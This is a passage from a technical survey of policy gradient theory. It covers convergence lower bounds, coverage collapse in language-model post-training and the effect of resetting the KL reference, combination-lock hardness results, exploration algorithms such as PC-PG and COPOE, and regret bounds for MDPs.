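When "continue" becomes the best action, its gradient is multiplied by this tiny factor, so recovery takes about $T^{3/2}$ updates. With only two actions, its probability would have fallen to about $1/T$, and recovery would have taken about $T$ updates. The third action raises the exponent from 1 to 3/2, and the effect compounds along the chain. If state 1 takes a million updates, state 3 takes about $10^9$, state 5 about $3\times10^{13}$, state 7 about $2\times10^{20}$ and state 9 about $2\times10^{30}$, again ignoring constant factors. The bottom of the chain consists of many copies of the same state, which share the weight of $\mu$. Learning there takes on the order of $|S|/\eta$ updates, which is why the bound depends on the number of states.

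Training on the chain is slow because the probability of the right action becomes very small, not because states are poorly covered. Li and colleagues added extra states that feed into the chain, so every numbered state above the bottom gets a share of visits of order $(1-\gamma)^2$, however large $|S|$ is. Mei, Xiao and colleagues had already proved a convergence rate for softmax gradient ascent that includes the reciprocal of the smallest probability that training ever gives to an optimal action. The chain shows how large that reciprocal can become.

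Changing the update or adding a penalty fixes this. From the same uniform $\mu$, projected gradient ascent and the penalised softmax updates of Agarwal and colleagues both have polynomial bounds. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the natural policy gradient is guaranteed an average gap of at most 0.07 in fewer than 600,000 updates, regardless of the number of states.

The constants in the proof require more than $10^{46}$ states, so this exact chain will not arise in practice. Still, the theorem rules out any guarantee for plain softmax gradient ascent that is polynomial in $D$, $|S|$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ alone.

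### Reward can rise while coverage collapses

Developers of language models start from a pretrained *base model* and then train it further with rewards, for example for correct answers to mathematics problems. This stage is called post-training, and it relies on the base model already producing good answers some of the time. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, express how often a policy $\pi$ does so through its *response coverage*,

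$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $\mathcal Y^*_x$ is the set of responses that earn the highest reward for it. For a single prompt this is the expected number of responses the model must generate before an optimal one appears. Small values are good, and the minimum is 1. If a model finds an optimal response with probability 0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, its coverage is $(2+100)/2=51$.

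Huang and colleagues treat a whole response as one action, which turns each prompt into a one-step problem. But a model builds a response token by token (a token is a word or part of one), so we can also treat every partly written response as a state. A response that the model never generates then includes states that training never reaches. Because the token probabilities multiply, a model that picks the right token 99 per cent of the time at each of 500 steps completes the response in only 0.66 per cent of attempts. When a prompt has just one optimal response, $1/\pi(\mathcal Y^*_x\mid x)$ is the mismatch ratio at the last state, which is how often the optimal policy reaches the finished response divided by how often the current policy does.

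The paper's Theorem 2.1 starts from a base model with a coverage of 6, which is good enough that the best of 26 sampled responses is optimal 99 per cent of the time. For a single prompt, the base model gives probability 1/6 to a response that earns 1, probability 1/3 to one that earns $1-3\varepsilon$, and a combined probability of 1/2 to about $1/\varepsilon$ others that earn nothing. REINFORCE updates a softmax policy with one parameter per response, using exact gradients.

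With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the second-best response earns 0.97 and the average reward at the start is 0.49. Each parameter grows in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage, which is $\tfrac16\times0.51=0.085$ for the best response and $\tfrac13\times0.48=0.16$ for the second-best. The second-best response pulls ahead because the base model produces it more often, and as its lead in probability widens, its parameter grows faster relative to that of the best response. By the time its probability is about 0.83 and that of the best response about 0.07, its parameter grows nine times as fast, and the best response is losing probability. Average reward still rises, because the second-best response is also taking probability from the worthless ones. According to the update equations, the probability of the best response falls to about $10^{-13}$ before it starts to rise. At a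 learning rate of 0.2, reaching the target takes more than $10^{15}$ updates, and the average reward is about 0.97 during nearly all of them.

In this case the policy stalls only 0.03 below the optimal reward. The construction depends on the target, and the policy always gets stuck about $3\varepsilon$ below the optimum, so the theorem concerns how long it takes to close a small gap. In an experiment on a modified version, where the two best responses earn 1 and 0.8, the policy plateaus at a lower reward, and exact-gradient REINFORCE first reached a reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps.

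### Why a penalty for leaving the base model doesn't help

Post-training often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that the learner maximises

$$\text{average reward}-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

A small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage still collapses for every value of $\eta$ that allows the learner to reach its target. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64 and any learning rate $\alpha$ up to 1/5, suppose the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum from update $T$ onwards. Then at some earlier update its coverage had reached $\exp(\Theta(1/\sqrt\varepsilon))$, where $\Theta$ hides constant factors, and the reward had risen at every update up to that point. The number of updates is at least

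$$T\ \ge\ \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\alpha=0.2$, coverage rises from 6 to more than $10^{10}$ and training takes at least $5.7\times10^{10}$ updates. These constants are loose, and at $\varepsilon=0.01$ the bound on coverage is uninformative. Without the penalty, the lower bound on updates grows as $\exp(1/(16\varepsilon))$ and is already $4\times10^{25}$ at $\varepsilon=0.001$.

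The penalty fails because it has to be weak. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each base probability by $e^{\eta r}$, so the best response is $\tfrac12e^{3\varepsilon\eta}$ times as likely as the second-best. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, this ratio must be at least 2, so $\eta$ must be at least $\log4/(3\varepsilon)$, which is about 46 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. A response whose probability has fallen a millionfold below its base level then gets a bonus of only $\log(10^6)/\eta\approx13.8/46\approx0.3$, and gradient ascent multiplies that bonus by the response's tiny probability.

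### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues show that a strong penalty works if its reference point moves. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round the learner replaces the base model in the penalty with its own latest policy $\pi_t$, and then solves the penalised problem approximately. The exact solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)},$$

which is a step of mirror descent. No response has a larger factor than an optimal one, so the share of optimal responses never falls.

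After $t$ exact rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{t\eta r}$. A fixed reference to the base model has the same solution if the penalty parameter is $t\eta$ instead of $\eta$, so resetting the reference changes only the path to that solution. Gradient ascent with the weak fixed penalty has to pass through a region where the best response has almost no probability. With resets, it moves through a series of nearby targets, each at least as well covered as the one before. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the recommended penalty has $\eta\approx0.72$, and 65 exact rounds reach the target.

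The general rate takes only a few lines to prove. Let $p_t$ be the probability that $\pi_t$ gives to the optimal responses for one prompt, $r^*$ their reward and $J(\pi_t)$ the policy's average reward on that prompt. Each round multiplies $p_t$ by $e^{\eta(r^*-b_t)}$, where $b_t$ comes from the normalisation and is never above the average reward after the round. Rewards rise from round to round, so after $T$ rounds

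$$1\ \ge\ p_T\ \ge\ p_0\,e^{\eta T(r^*-J(\pi_T))}.$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over prompts bounds the gap by $\log(\mathcal C_{\text{base}})/(\eta T)$. The initial coverage $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}$ replaces the number of actions, which appeared inside the logarithm in the corresponding term for the natural policy gradient from a uniform start. Because the dependence is logarithmic, making $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}$ a thousand times larger raises the required $\eta T\varepsilon$ by only about seven.

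Real learners solve each round only approximately, and errors in one round carry over to the next. Huang and colleagues require each round's KL divergence from the exact solution to be at most $1/(64\,\mathcal C_{\text{base}}T^2\log(eT))$. The gap is then at most $\log(2\mathcal C_{\text{base}})/(\eta T)$, and on most prompts every policy along the way generates optimal responses at least half as often as the base model does. In the example, this means about 350 rounds, each with a KL divergence of at most about $3\times10^{-9}$, and the coverage guarantee holds for roughly 80 per cent of prompts.

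The paper then bounds the total cost for a simplified version of PPO that omits PPO's clipping of probability ratios. In each round the learner draws a batch of responses from $\pi_t$ and takes many gradient steps on it, reweighting the responses as the policy moves away from $\pi_t$. With $\eta=1/B$, the number of gradient steps is of order

$$\frac{\mathcal C_{\text{base}}\,B^3}{\varepsilon^3},$$

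up to logarithmic factors, and the number of samples is larger by a factor of about $d$. The policy is a softmax of a linear function of $d$ fixed features, and $B$ is the largest feature length times the length of the weight vector that gives the rewards. The cube comes from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, each of which needs an accuracy of order $\varepsilon^2$.

Within a round, the convergence argument uses a ratio similar to the one in gradient domination, but it compares the current policy with the round's own target instead of an optimal policy. The strong penalty keeps that ratio below $e^4$, or about 55, at every step. On the modified example, reaching a reward of 0.99 took 520 steps when the reference was reset every 10 steps, 2,911 when it was reset every 100 steps, and 7,364 when it stayed fixed.

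The polynomial bound on gradient steps holds only for these softmax policies with fixed features, and assumes the reward is linear in those features. The features of deep networks change during training, and probability ratios can be large over responses of hundreds of tokens. For general policy classes, Huang and colleagues show that clipping keeps the number of samples polynomial, but only if the learner can solve each round's problem and the class contains the solution. It is still unknown whether clipping protects coverage without a penalty.

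Some training recipes, including those for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, already reset the reference, while others omit the penalty. Recipes also commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch, which may be too few to solve the round's problem accurately. Resets can't create coverage that the base model lacks. If the base model never produces an optimal response to some prompt, $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}$ is infinite. A version of the theorem still compares the resulting policy with any policy that the base model does cover.

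### A policy class that cannot use the coverage

In a tabular or one-step problem, each part of a policy can change independently, but in a restricted class a change that helps in one state may hurt in another. Policy search by dynamic programming handles this if the class is policy complete, meaning that improving any policy in the class at each state gives another policy in the class. This is a much stronger condition than *realizability*, which only requires the class to contain an optimal policy.

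*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* and Li's thesis show that without policy completeness the algorithm can fail even when the concentrability coefficient is small. The paper's smallest example has two steps and a $\mu$ that gives weight to a state the agent can never reach. The problem below works similarly, and its class has two rules, "always left" and "always right".

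| State | Step | Restart weight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, the real start | 1 | 0.5 | earns 0 | earns 0.8 |
| $t$, unreachable | 1 | 0.5 | earns 0.9 | earns 0, leads to $z$ |
| $g$, where all other actions lead | 2 | 0.999 | earns 0 | earns 0 |
| $z$ | 2 | 0.001 | earns 0 | earns 1 |

The policy "always right" is optimal in every state, so the class is realizable. From the real start, the agent visits only $s$ and $g$, so the concentrability coefficient is 2.

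At step 2 the rules differ only at $z$. A learner with 500 samples has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing $z$. The rules then tie, and it may choose "left". If it does, going right at $t$ in step 1 earns 0, so "left" averages $(0+0.9)/2=0.45$ over the restart states and "right" averages $(0.8+0)/2=0.40$. The learner chooses "left" again, and from the real start it earns 0 instead of 0.8. If we lower the weight of $z$ to one in a million, the learner needs about a million samples to see it, but the coefficient is still 2. So no bound on the number of samples that depends only on the coefficient, the horizon and the size of the class can hold.

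The agent never goes to $z$, so the mistake there would be harmless by itself. It causes harm because it changes the best action at $t$, and the class has no rule that goes left at $t$ and right at $s$. A policy-complete class would contain that rule.

Conservative policy iteration has the same problem. If it starts from "always left", the advantage of going right is 0.8 at $s$ and −0.9 at $t$. The average is −0.05, so the algorithm stops immediately.

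A designer can avoid unreachable states by building $\mu$ as a mixture of the state distributions of policies in the class. The paper shows that, with such a $\mu$, policy search by dynamic programming still needs, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows as the concentrability coefficient raised to a power proportional to the horizon $H$, because its errors compound from step to step. If that power were exactly $H$, a coefficient of 4 and a horizon of 20 would make this factor $4^{20}$, or about $10^{12}$.

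### A lock that restarts cannot open

These failures are specific to particular algorithms. The paper also proves a more general limit on learning with restarts alone when the policy class need not contain an optimal policy. For some class of $2^H$ policies and some $\mu$ with a concentrability coefficient of 6, any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class needs $2^{\Omega(H)}$ samples to come within 1/16 of the value of the best policy in the class.

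The environment is a combination lock with two actions per step. The policy class contains every fixed sequence of $H$ actions, and one of them, the secret sequence, opens the lock. The agent starts in a good state and stays in one as long as it follows the secret sequence. One wrong action sends it to bad states for the rest of the episode, and the final reward is then 1 or 0 with equal probability. The agent can't see whether its state is good or bad. It sees only one of exponentially many observations, so practically no observation appears twice.

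From the second step on, $\mu$ also includes *distractor* states, which the agent can't reach from the real start. They behave like good states except that the last reward is reversed. A restart lands in a good state with probability 1/4, in a distractor with probability 1/4 and in a bad state with probability 1/2. The table gives the average final reward for each way of playing after a restart.

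| Actions played after the restart | From a good state | From a distractor | From a bad state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The secret sequence | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The secret sequence with the last action changed | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Anything else | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every sequence looks the same, so restarts don't help identify the secret one. From the real start, the secret sequence earns 1 and every other sequence earns at most 1/2, but the only way to find it is to guess. With thirty steps, there are about a billion sequences to guess from.

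The policy that is optimal in every state must play a different last action in distractors, and a fixed sequence of actions can't do that. The lower bound therefore doesn't apply to realizable classes. The paper left open whether some other algorithm could succeed with restarts and a realizable class.

### What more access to the environment buys

A learner that can query the result of any action in any state still needs a good $\mu$. The paper gives another lock in which the class is policy complete and some restart distribution has a coefficient of 2, but the learner is not given that distribution and again needs $2^{\Omega(H)}$ samples. Good states show one of $2^H$ observations and bad states one of $2^{2H}$, so with twenty steps, a learner that picks observations at random finds a good one about once in a million tries.

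Letting the learner return to any state it has already seen, as well as restart from $\mu$, does help. The paper calls this combination *hybrid resets*. In the lock with distractors, the learner can go back to the same final observation and try both actions. It can tell from the rewards whether the state was good, bad or a distractor, and then work backwards from the last step.

The paper's algorithm, PLHR, extends this idea to *Block MDPs*, environments with a small number $S$ of hidden states, each of which produces its own set of observations. PLHR builds a *policy emulator*, a small table of sampled observations with estimated transitions and rewards, in which every policy in the class has nearly the same value as in the real environment. To decide which table entries a new observation resembles, the learner goes back to it and runs a limited set of test policies. If two observations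 give similar returns under all of these policies, the learner treats them as interchangeable. It then checks the table's predictions for the test policies against real runs. If a prediction is wrong, it finds the faulty transition, corrects it and resumes from that step. Finally, it picks the policy with the highest value in the table.

No assumption about the policy class is necessary, and the number of samples depends only on the logarithm of its size. The method does need a stronger form of coverage, in which $\mu$ gives enough weight to the states that follow any single state and action, however rarely a policy goes there. With $C$ for the corresponding ratio, the bound is

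$$\frac{C^4 S^{24} A^{30} H^{39}}{\varepsilon^{18}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, unlike the cost of the lock with restarts alone, but for ten steps the factor $H^{39}$ is already $10^{39}$. The paper leaves open whether hybrid resets are enough beyond Block MDPs.

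## How can an algorithm widen its own coverage?

A learner that cannot choose where its episodes start, and has no base model that already does well, must find the useful states itself and then keep sampling them. Scherrer and Geist's iterative scheme, which restarts from the states that the latest policy visits, can get stuck because nothing rewards the agent for going anywhere new. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020), short for policy cover–policy gradient, adds a reward for reaching new states and keeps every earlier policy, so the learner can return to any region it has already found.

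### A cover made of past policies

The *policy cover* is the set of all policies that training has produced so far. In a problem small enough for a table, each round of PC-PG has five steps:

1. Estimate the share of its time that the newest policy spends on each state-action pair, and add it to a running total for that pair.
2. Call a pair *known* if its total has reached a threshold, and call a state known if all its actions are known.
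3. Add a bonus of $1/(1-\gamma)$ to the reward of every unknown pair. One visit is then worth as much as collecting the top reward of 1 for ever.
4. Run the natural policy gradient on the reward plus the bonus. To get a training sample, pick a policy from the cover at random, run it from the real start, and stop with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. The current policy takes over from there, and the critic learns from its return.
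5. Add the resulting policy to the cover.

PC-PG runs its old policies from the real start and uses the states where they stop as its restart distribution, so it never has to reset the environment anywhere else. In unknown states, it picks at random among the actions that carry a bonus instead of training the policy.

PC-PG normally begins with a random policy, which already spends 0.82 of its time at $U$ in the two-state example. To make the example harder, suppose the threshold is 1 and the cover starts with the stuck policy, which always plays "stay" and "bad".

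| Round | Unknown actions | New policy | Value from $s_0$ | Time on unknown pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | all | stay; bad | 1 | – |
| 1 to 3 | go, good, bad | go; coin toss at $U$ | 4.5 | 1 |
| 4 to 10 | go | go; good | 9 | 0.1 |
| 11 onwards | none | go; good | 9 | 0 |

The stuck policy makes "stay" known at once, so only "go" carries a bonus at $s_0$ and the next policy takes it. After three rounds, both actions at $U$ are known. The four policies in the cover spend 0.675 of their time at $U$, which gives a mismatch coefficient of 1.33. The natural policy gradient then has enough data at $U$ to learn to choose "good". "Go" stays unknown until round 10 because the agent takes it only once per run, but the policy is optimal by then.

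### Known states and the chance of leaving them

The proof compares the new policy with an optimal one using an imaginary task, which has an extra action in every unknown state. The extra action keeps the agent in that state and gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the optimal policy acts as usual in known states and takes the extra action as soon as it reaches an unknown one, its return is at least as high as in the real task, because no real reward exceeds 1.

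The learned policy does no worse than this in unknown states, because the bonus alone is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ there. By the performance difference lemma, any shortfall must therefore come from known states, where the critic is accurate. If the critic's mean squared error over the mixture of $n$ policies is $e$, its squared error is at most $en/m$ at any state-action pair whose total has reached a threshold $m$, because that pair makes up at least $m/n$ of the mixture.

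What remains is to subtract the bonuses, which the real task doesn't pay. If $p$ is the *escape probability*, the share of its time that the learned policy spends on unknown pairs, then

$$V^*(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0)\;\le\;\text{error on known states}+\frac{p}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound has the same form as the subset bound, except that the term for uncovered states depends on how often the learned policy visits them, which the learner can measure, instead of on the unknown $d^*$.

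(The lemma in the PC-PG paper has only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the last term. But the agent collects the bonus on every visit. In rounds 1 to 3 of the example it collects 10 at every step, for a total of 100. Correcting this raises the power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the number of samples and leaves the power of $1/\varepsilon$ alone.)

The escape probability can be large in a few rounds but not in many. A policy with escape probability $p$ adds $p$ to the totals of unknown pairs. Each pair can take in at most $m+1$ before it becomes known: up to $m$ while it is below the threshold, and at most 1 in the round that crosses it. Over all rounds, therefore,

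$$\sum_n p_n\;\le\;|S||A|(m+1).$$

In the example the limit is $4\times2=8$, and the actual sum is $3\times1+7\times0.1=3.7$. The best of the $N$ policies loses no more than they do on average, so the escape term is at most $100\times8/N$. This bound falls to 0.1 after 8,000 rounds, though the example took only three. A higher threshold makes the critic more accurate in known states but requires more rounds.

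### Features instead of tables

Counting visits to every state-action pair is impractical when there are many states. PC-PG's general version instead describes each pair by $d$ features and treats it as known if past policies have often visited pairs with similar features. The learner can then find a substantially new direction in feature space only $d$ times, up to logarithmic factors, instead of $|S||A|$ times.

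The theorem guarantees a near-optimal policy in a *linear MDP*, where the rewards and the probability of each next state are linear functions of the features. A tabular MDP is the special case with one feature per state-action pair. In a linear MDP the critic can fit the values exactly, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the relative condition number $\kappa$, which the earlier analysis of the natural policy gradient with a linear critic had to assume was finite.

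If the environment isn't linear in the features, the bound on the gap grows by $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{|A|\,\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the transfer error, with the critic's best fit now taken over the cover.

Keeping this error small is a weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which one action at the start earns 1/2 and the other leads into a deep binary tree whose features may be arbitrarily bad. Because the features outside the tree have nothing in common with those inside it, PC-PG is guaranteed a value of nearly 1/2, though it may miss a better policy inside the tree.

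### What the guarantee costs, and how COPOE cuts it

PC-PG's bound on the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^{11}$ for a gap of order $\varepsilon$. *Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation* (Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal, 2021) reduces this to $1/\varepsilon^3$ with an algorithm called COPOE. The table shows how these exponents arise, leaving out the horizon and logarithms.

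| | PC-PG | COPOE |
|---|---|---|
| Times the learner solves a new bonus problem | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | $d$ |
| Fresh batches of data for each problem | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Runs in each batch | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Total | $1/\varepsilon^{11}$ | $d^3/\varepsilon^3$ |

PC-PG solves a new policy optimisation problem in every round, although the bonuses often barely change between rounds. COPOE solves a new one only when the determinant of the feature covariance matrix has doubled. In the tabular case, this determinant is the product of the running visitation totals of the $d$ state-action pairs, each plus a small constant, so it can double only about $d\log N$ times in $N$ rounds.

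PC-PG also collects new runs after every policy update, whereas COPOE reuses a batch for many updates by importance sampling. Importance weights usually grow very large over long runs, but COPOE's stay below 2 for about $(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}$ updates because successive natural gradient policies are so similar. Here $K$ is the number of updates per problem.

The last saving comes from the bonus, which COPOE also adds in known states and which shrinks as data accumulate. The critic subtracts the whole bonus before fitting the returns, then adds back only half. With high probability, its estimate is too low for the task with bonuses but still high enough for the task without them. Zanette and colleagues show that this one-sided error saves a factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

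With the horizon included, COPOE's bound is $d^3/((1-\gamma)^{13}\varepsilon^3)$. In the two-state example, where $d=4$, this is about $6\times10^{17}$ samples for a gap of 0.1. PC-PG's theorem requires roughly $10^{34}$ for a gap of 0.4, even with the smallest reasonable limit on the critic's weights. Both are worst-case bounds and are absurdly large for a problem with four state-action pairs, but COPOE's grows more slowly. Methods that learn action values directly need only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples in linear MDPs. Zanette and colleagues left open whether one method could match that rate and also tolerate bad features as well as COPOE does.

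### Remembering both ends of a lock

An exploration bonus alone does not guarantee lasting coverage, because a single policy can lose the ability to reach states it has already explored. Agarwal and colleagues tested PC-PG on an environment with two combination locks, where the agent's first action determines which lock it enters. At each step, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end. Each correct step in a lock of length $H$ carries a penalty of $1/H$, which encourages the agent to give up early. The reward at the end is 5 in one lock and 2 in the other.

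They compared three agents over 20 random seeds: plain PPO, PPO with a popular novelty bonus called random network distillation (RND), and a version of PC-PG that uses PPO in place of the natural policy gradient. The table shows the share of seeds on which each agent succeeded.

| Lock length | PPO | PPO with RND bonus | PC-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
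| 15 | 0% | 55% | 100% |

PPO learned to go to the dead end. The RND agent usually reached the end of one lock, but then its policy became nearly deterministic and stopped visiting the other lock, so it found the better prize about half the time. PC-PG kept the policies that reached the end of each lock. The theorem doesn't apply to this experiment because the policies were neural networks and the bonus had a different form.

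### Exploring first, with any optimiser

Curious Explorer, by Miani and colleagues, explores before it learns the task. In each round it lists the *poorly visited* states, those whose accumulated visits are below a threshold. It then trains a policy, with any optimiser, on a reward of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere, ignoring the task's reward. Half of the training runs begin at the real start and half at states that the previous exploring policy visited. After the last round, the algorithm uses the accumulated visits as a restart distribution for learning the task.

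The argument resembles the one for escape probabilities. If some policy could reach the poorly visited states often, a good optimiser would find a policy that reaches them at least half as often, up to its error. The visits would accumulate and the states would leave the list. Let $L$ be the poorly visited states after $N$ rounds, $\beta$ a constant threshold and $\varepsilon_n$ the optimiser's error in round $n$, on a scale where values lie between 0 and 1. Then, with high probability, for every policy $\pi$,

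$$d^\pi(L)\;\le\;\frac2N\Big(\sum_n\varepsilon_n+\beta|S|+|S|\Big).$$

This limits how often *any* policy can visit neglected states, which is the condition required to turn the subset bound into a certificate. Each state outside $L$ has accumulated more than $\beta$ of visits, which gives a lower bound on its average share of visits over the rounds.

Strengthening one of the two guarantees weakens the other. With a constant threshold, the average share outside $L$ may be as small as $\beta/N$, so the ratio of $d^*$ to that average can grow with the number of rounds. If the threshold grows as $\beta n$ instead, the ratio is at most $1/\beta$, but the bound on visits to the neglected states contains a term $2\beta|S|$ that more rounds don't reduce. In the two-state example, keeping the loss from this term below 0.1 requires $\beta=0.00025$, which allows a ratio of up to 4,000.

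The argument has another gap, because the lower bound concerns the average over all rounds, but the algorithm restarts from the latest round's visits. A state's weight in those visits can fall by a factor of up to $2/(1-\gamma)$ per round, or 20 when $\gamma=0.9$. Miani and colleagues acknowledge that they can prove the final mismatch coefficient is finite but cannot give an explicit bound on it, although it was usually moderate in their experiments.

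The same difficulty affects the exploration phase. When REINFORCE is the optimiser, the bound on its error $\varepsilon_n$ contains the square of the largest ratio between any policy's visits and the current restart distribution. The error also shrinks only as the sixth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes 64 times as many. The method also needs separate runs to estimate the visits, and few enough states to track each one in a table.

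### Bonuses inside the policy update

Another line of work gives up on building a restart distribution and bounds the cost of learning directly. An agent plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, always from the same start, and pays a loss between 0 and 1 at each step. The losses may change from one episode to the next, even adversarially, and the agent sees only the losses on its own path. Its *regret* is

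$$\text{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T V^{\pi_t}(\ell_t)-\min_\pi\sum_{t=1}^T V^\pi(\ell_t),$$

where $V^\pi(\ell_t)$ is the expected total loss of policy $\pi$ in episode $t$. The regret is how much more the agent lost during training than the best fixed policy would have. If the losses don't change, a policy picked at random from the $T$ that the agent played has an expected gap of $\text{Reg}_T/T$.

Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, prove that policy optimisation with unknown transitions has regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms and a term of order $S^3A$ that grows only logarithmically with $T$. Here $S$ counts the states at all steps together. The method needs no restarts, and the bound depends on the size of the table instead of a mismatch coefficient, whether or not a good policy visits most of the table.

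With fixed losses, reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Suppose a lock has 50 steps, two actions and two visible states per step, "on track" and "off track", so that $S=100$, and the only reward is 1 for success at the end. The formula then gives about $5\times10^9$ episodes for a gap of 0.1, while a random player would need about $10^{15}$ to open the lock once. The bound is not useful for the lock that restarts failed on, because the agent there could see exponentially many different observations and $S$ counts all of them.

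The exploration comes from how the algorithm estimates values. When the agent visits a pair, the algorithm divides the observed loss by an upper estimate of the probability of that visit, plus a small constant. A loss of 1 on a pair that the agent visits one time in a hundred therefore enters as nearly 100. The algorithm then gives each state a "soft" value,

$$\hat V(s)=-\frac1\eta\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-\eta\hat Q(s,a)},$$

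which is never above the ordinary average of the estimated losses $\hat Q$. The shortfall acts as a bonus. Suppose there are two equally likely actions and $\eta=0.01$. If their estimated losses are 100 and 0, the average is 50 and the soft value is 38, a bonus of 12. If the agent visits the pair half the time, the estimates are 2 and 0 and the bonus is 0.005. Allowing for how often each case occurs, the rare pair still gets about 50 times the bonus.

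Where the transitions are uncertain, the algorithm uses the most favourable ones consistent with the data. Each state's soft value feeds into the estimates one step earlier, so the optimism spreads back to the start. The algorithm then updates the policy with the same exponential rule as the natural policy gradient.

An earlier method by Luo, Wei and Lee (2021) computed its bonuses separately and had regret of order $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$. Removing one factor of $H$ cuts the required episodes by a factor of $H^2$, which is 2,500 in the lock. Methods that optimise over whole visitation distributions had already reached $HS\sqrt{AT}$, but with more computation. The known lower bound is $H\sqrt{SAT}$, so a gap of $\sqrt S$ remains between the upper and lower bounds. Li and Tsuchiya extend their result to transitions that are linear in known features, but that bound also grows with the number of states.

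### Paying less when the problem is easy

Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, replace the number of episodes with measures of how hard the losses and transitions turned out to be. Their main terms are

$$\sqrt{H^3S^2A\,\Lambda}+\sqrt{S^2A\,Q_{\text{trans}}}.$$

$\Lambda$ is the smallest of several quantities, so it is small if the comparison policy's total loss is small, if the losses stay close to some fixed baseline, or if they change little from episode to episode. $Q_{\text{trans}}$ sums how much the expected future loss varies with the random next state, along the agent's own path.

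In a deterministic environment with fixed losses, such as the lock or the two-state example, both quantities are zero. The regret then grows only as $\log^2T$, and the number of episodes needed to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. But the constants are large. The remaining terms include $H^3S^2A$, which is $2.5\times10^9$ for the 50-step lock.

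The same algorithm has logarithmic regret when the losses are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the best action in each state beats the others by a clear margin. A lower bound in the paper shows that some dependence on the transitions is unavoidable. Even if the losses never change and the agent sees all of them after every episode, learning random transitions can cause regret of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$.

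### Coverage as the objective

Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, drop the reward altogether and optimise coverage itself. The designer gives each state-action pair a weight $w(s,a)$ for how important it is to sample. The agent then maximises a function of its long-run shares $d(s,a)$ whose slope for each pair is

$$\left(\frac{w(s,a)}{d(s,a)}\right)^k,\qquad k\ge1.$$

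Suppose two pairs have equal weights and the agent spends 0.9 of its time on one and 0.1 on the other. The less-visited pair's slope is 9 times as large for $k=1$, 81 times for $k=2$ and about 59,000 times for $k=5$.

At $k=1$ the agent matches the weights as closely as it can in KL divergence, and at $k=2$ it minimises the weighted average of $w/d$. As $k$ grows without limit, it minimises the largest $w/d$, which is the mismatch coefficient over state-action pairs with $w$ replacing the optimal policy's visits. If the designer knew those visits and used them as $w$, the method would find the best restart distribution that a single policy can produce. Without that knowledge, equal weights direct some of the agent's effort to pairs that no good policy uses.

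The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for the current slopes and runs it, for longer each time. After $t$ steps the objective is within order $t^{-1/3}$ of its maximum, so halving the error takes eight times as many steps. The constant in this bound contains a factor of $(w_{\max}/\eta)^k$, where $\eta$ sets the minimum share for every pair. With a largest weight of 0.5 and $\eta=0.01$, the factor is already about $10^{17}$ at $k=10$, so the theorem is little help when the objective is close to the worst-case one.

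The guarantee also requires a problem small enough to represent in a table, known transition probabilities, and an environment in which every policy settles into a single long-run distribution. Gu and colleagues say the method can be extended to unknown transitions but do not analyse that case. The two-state example does not meet the last condition, called ergodicity.
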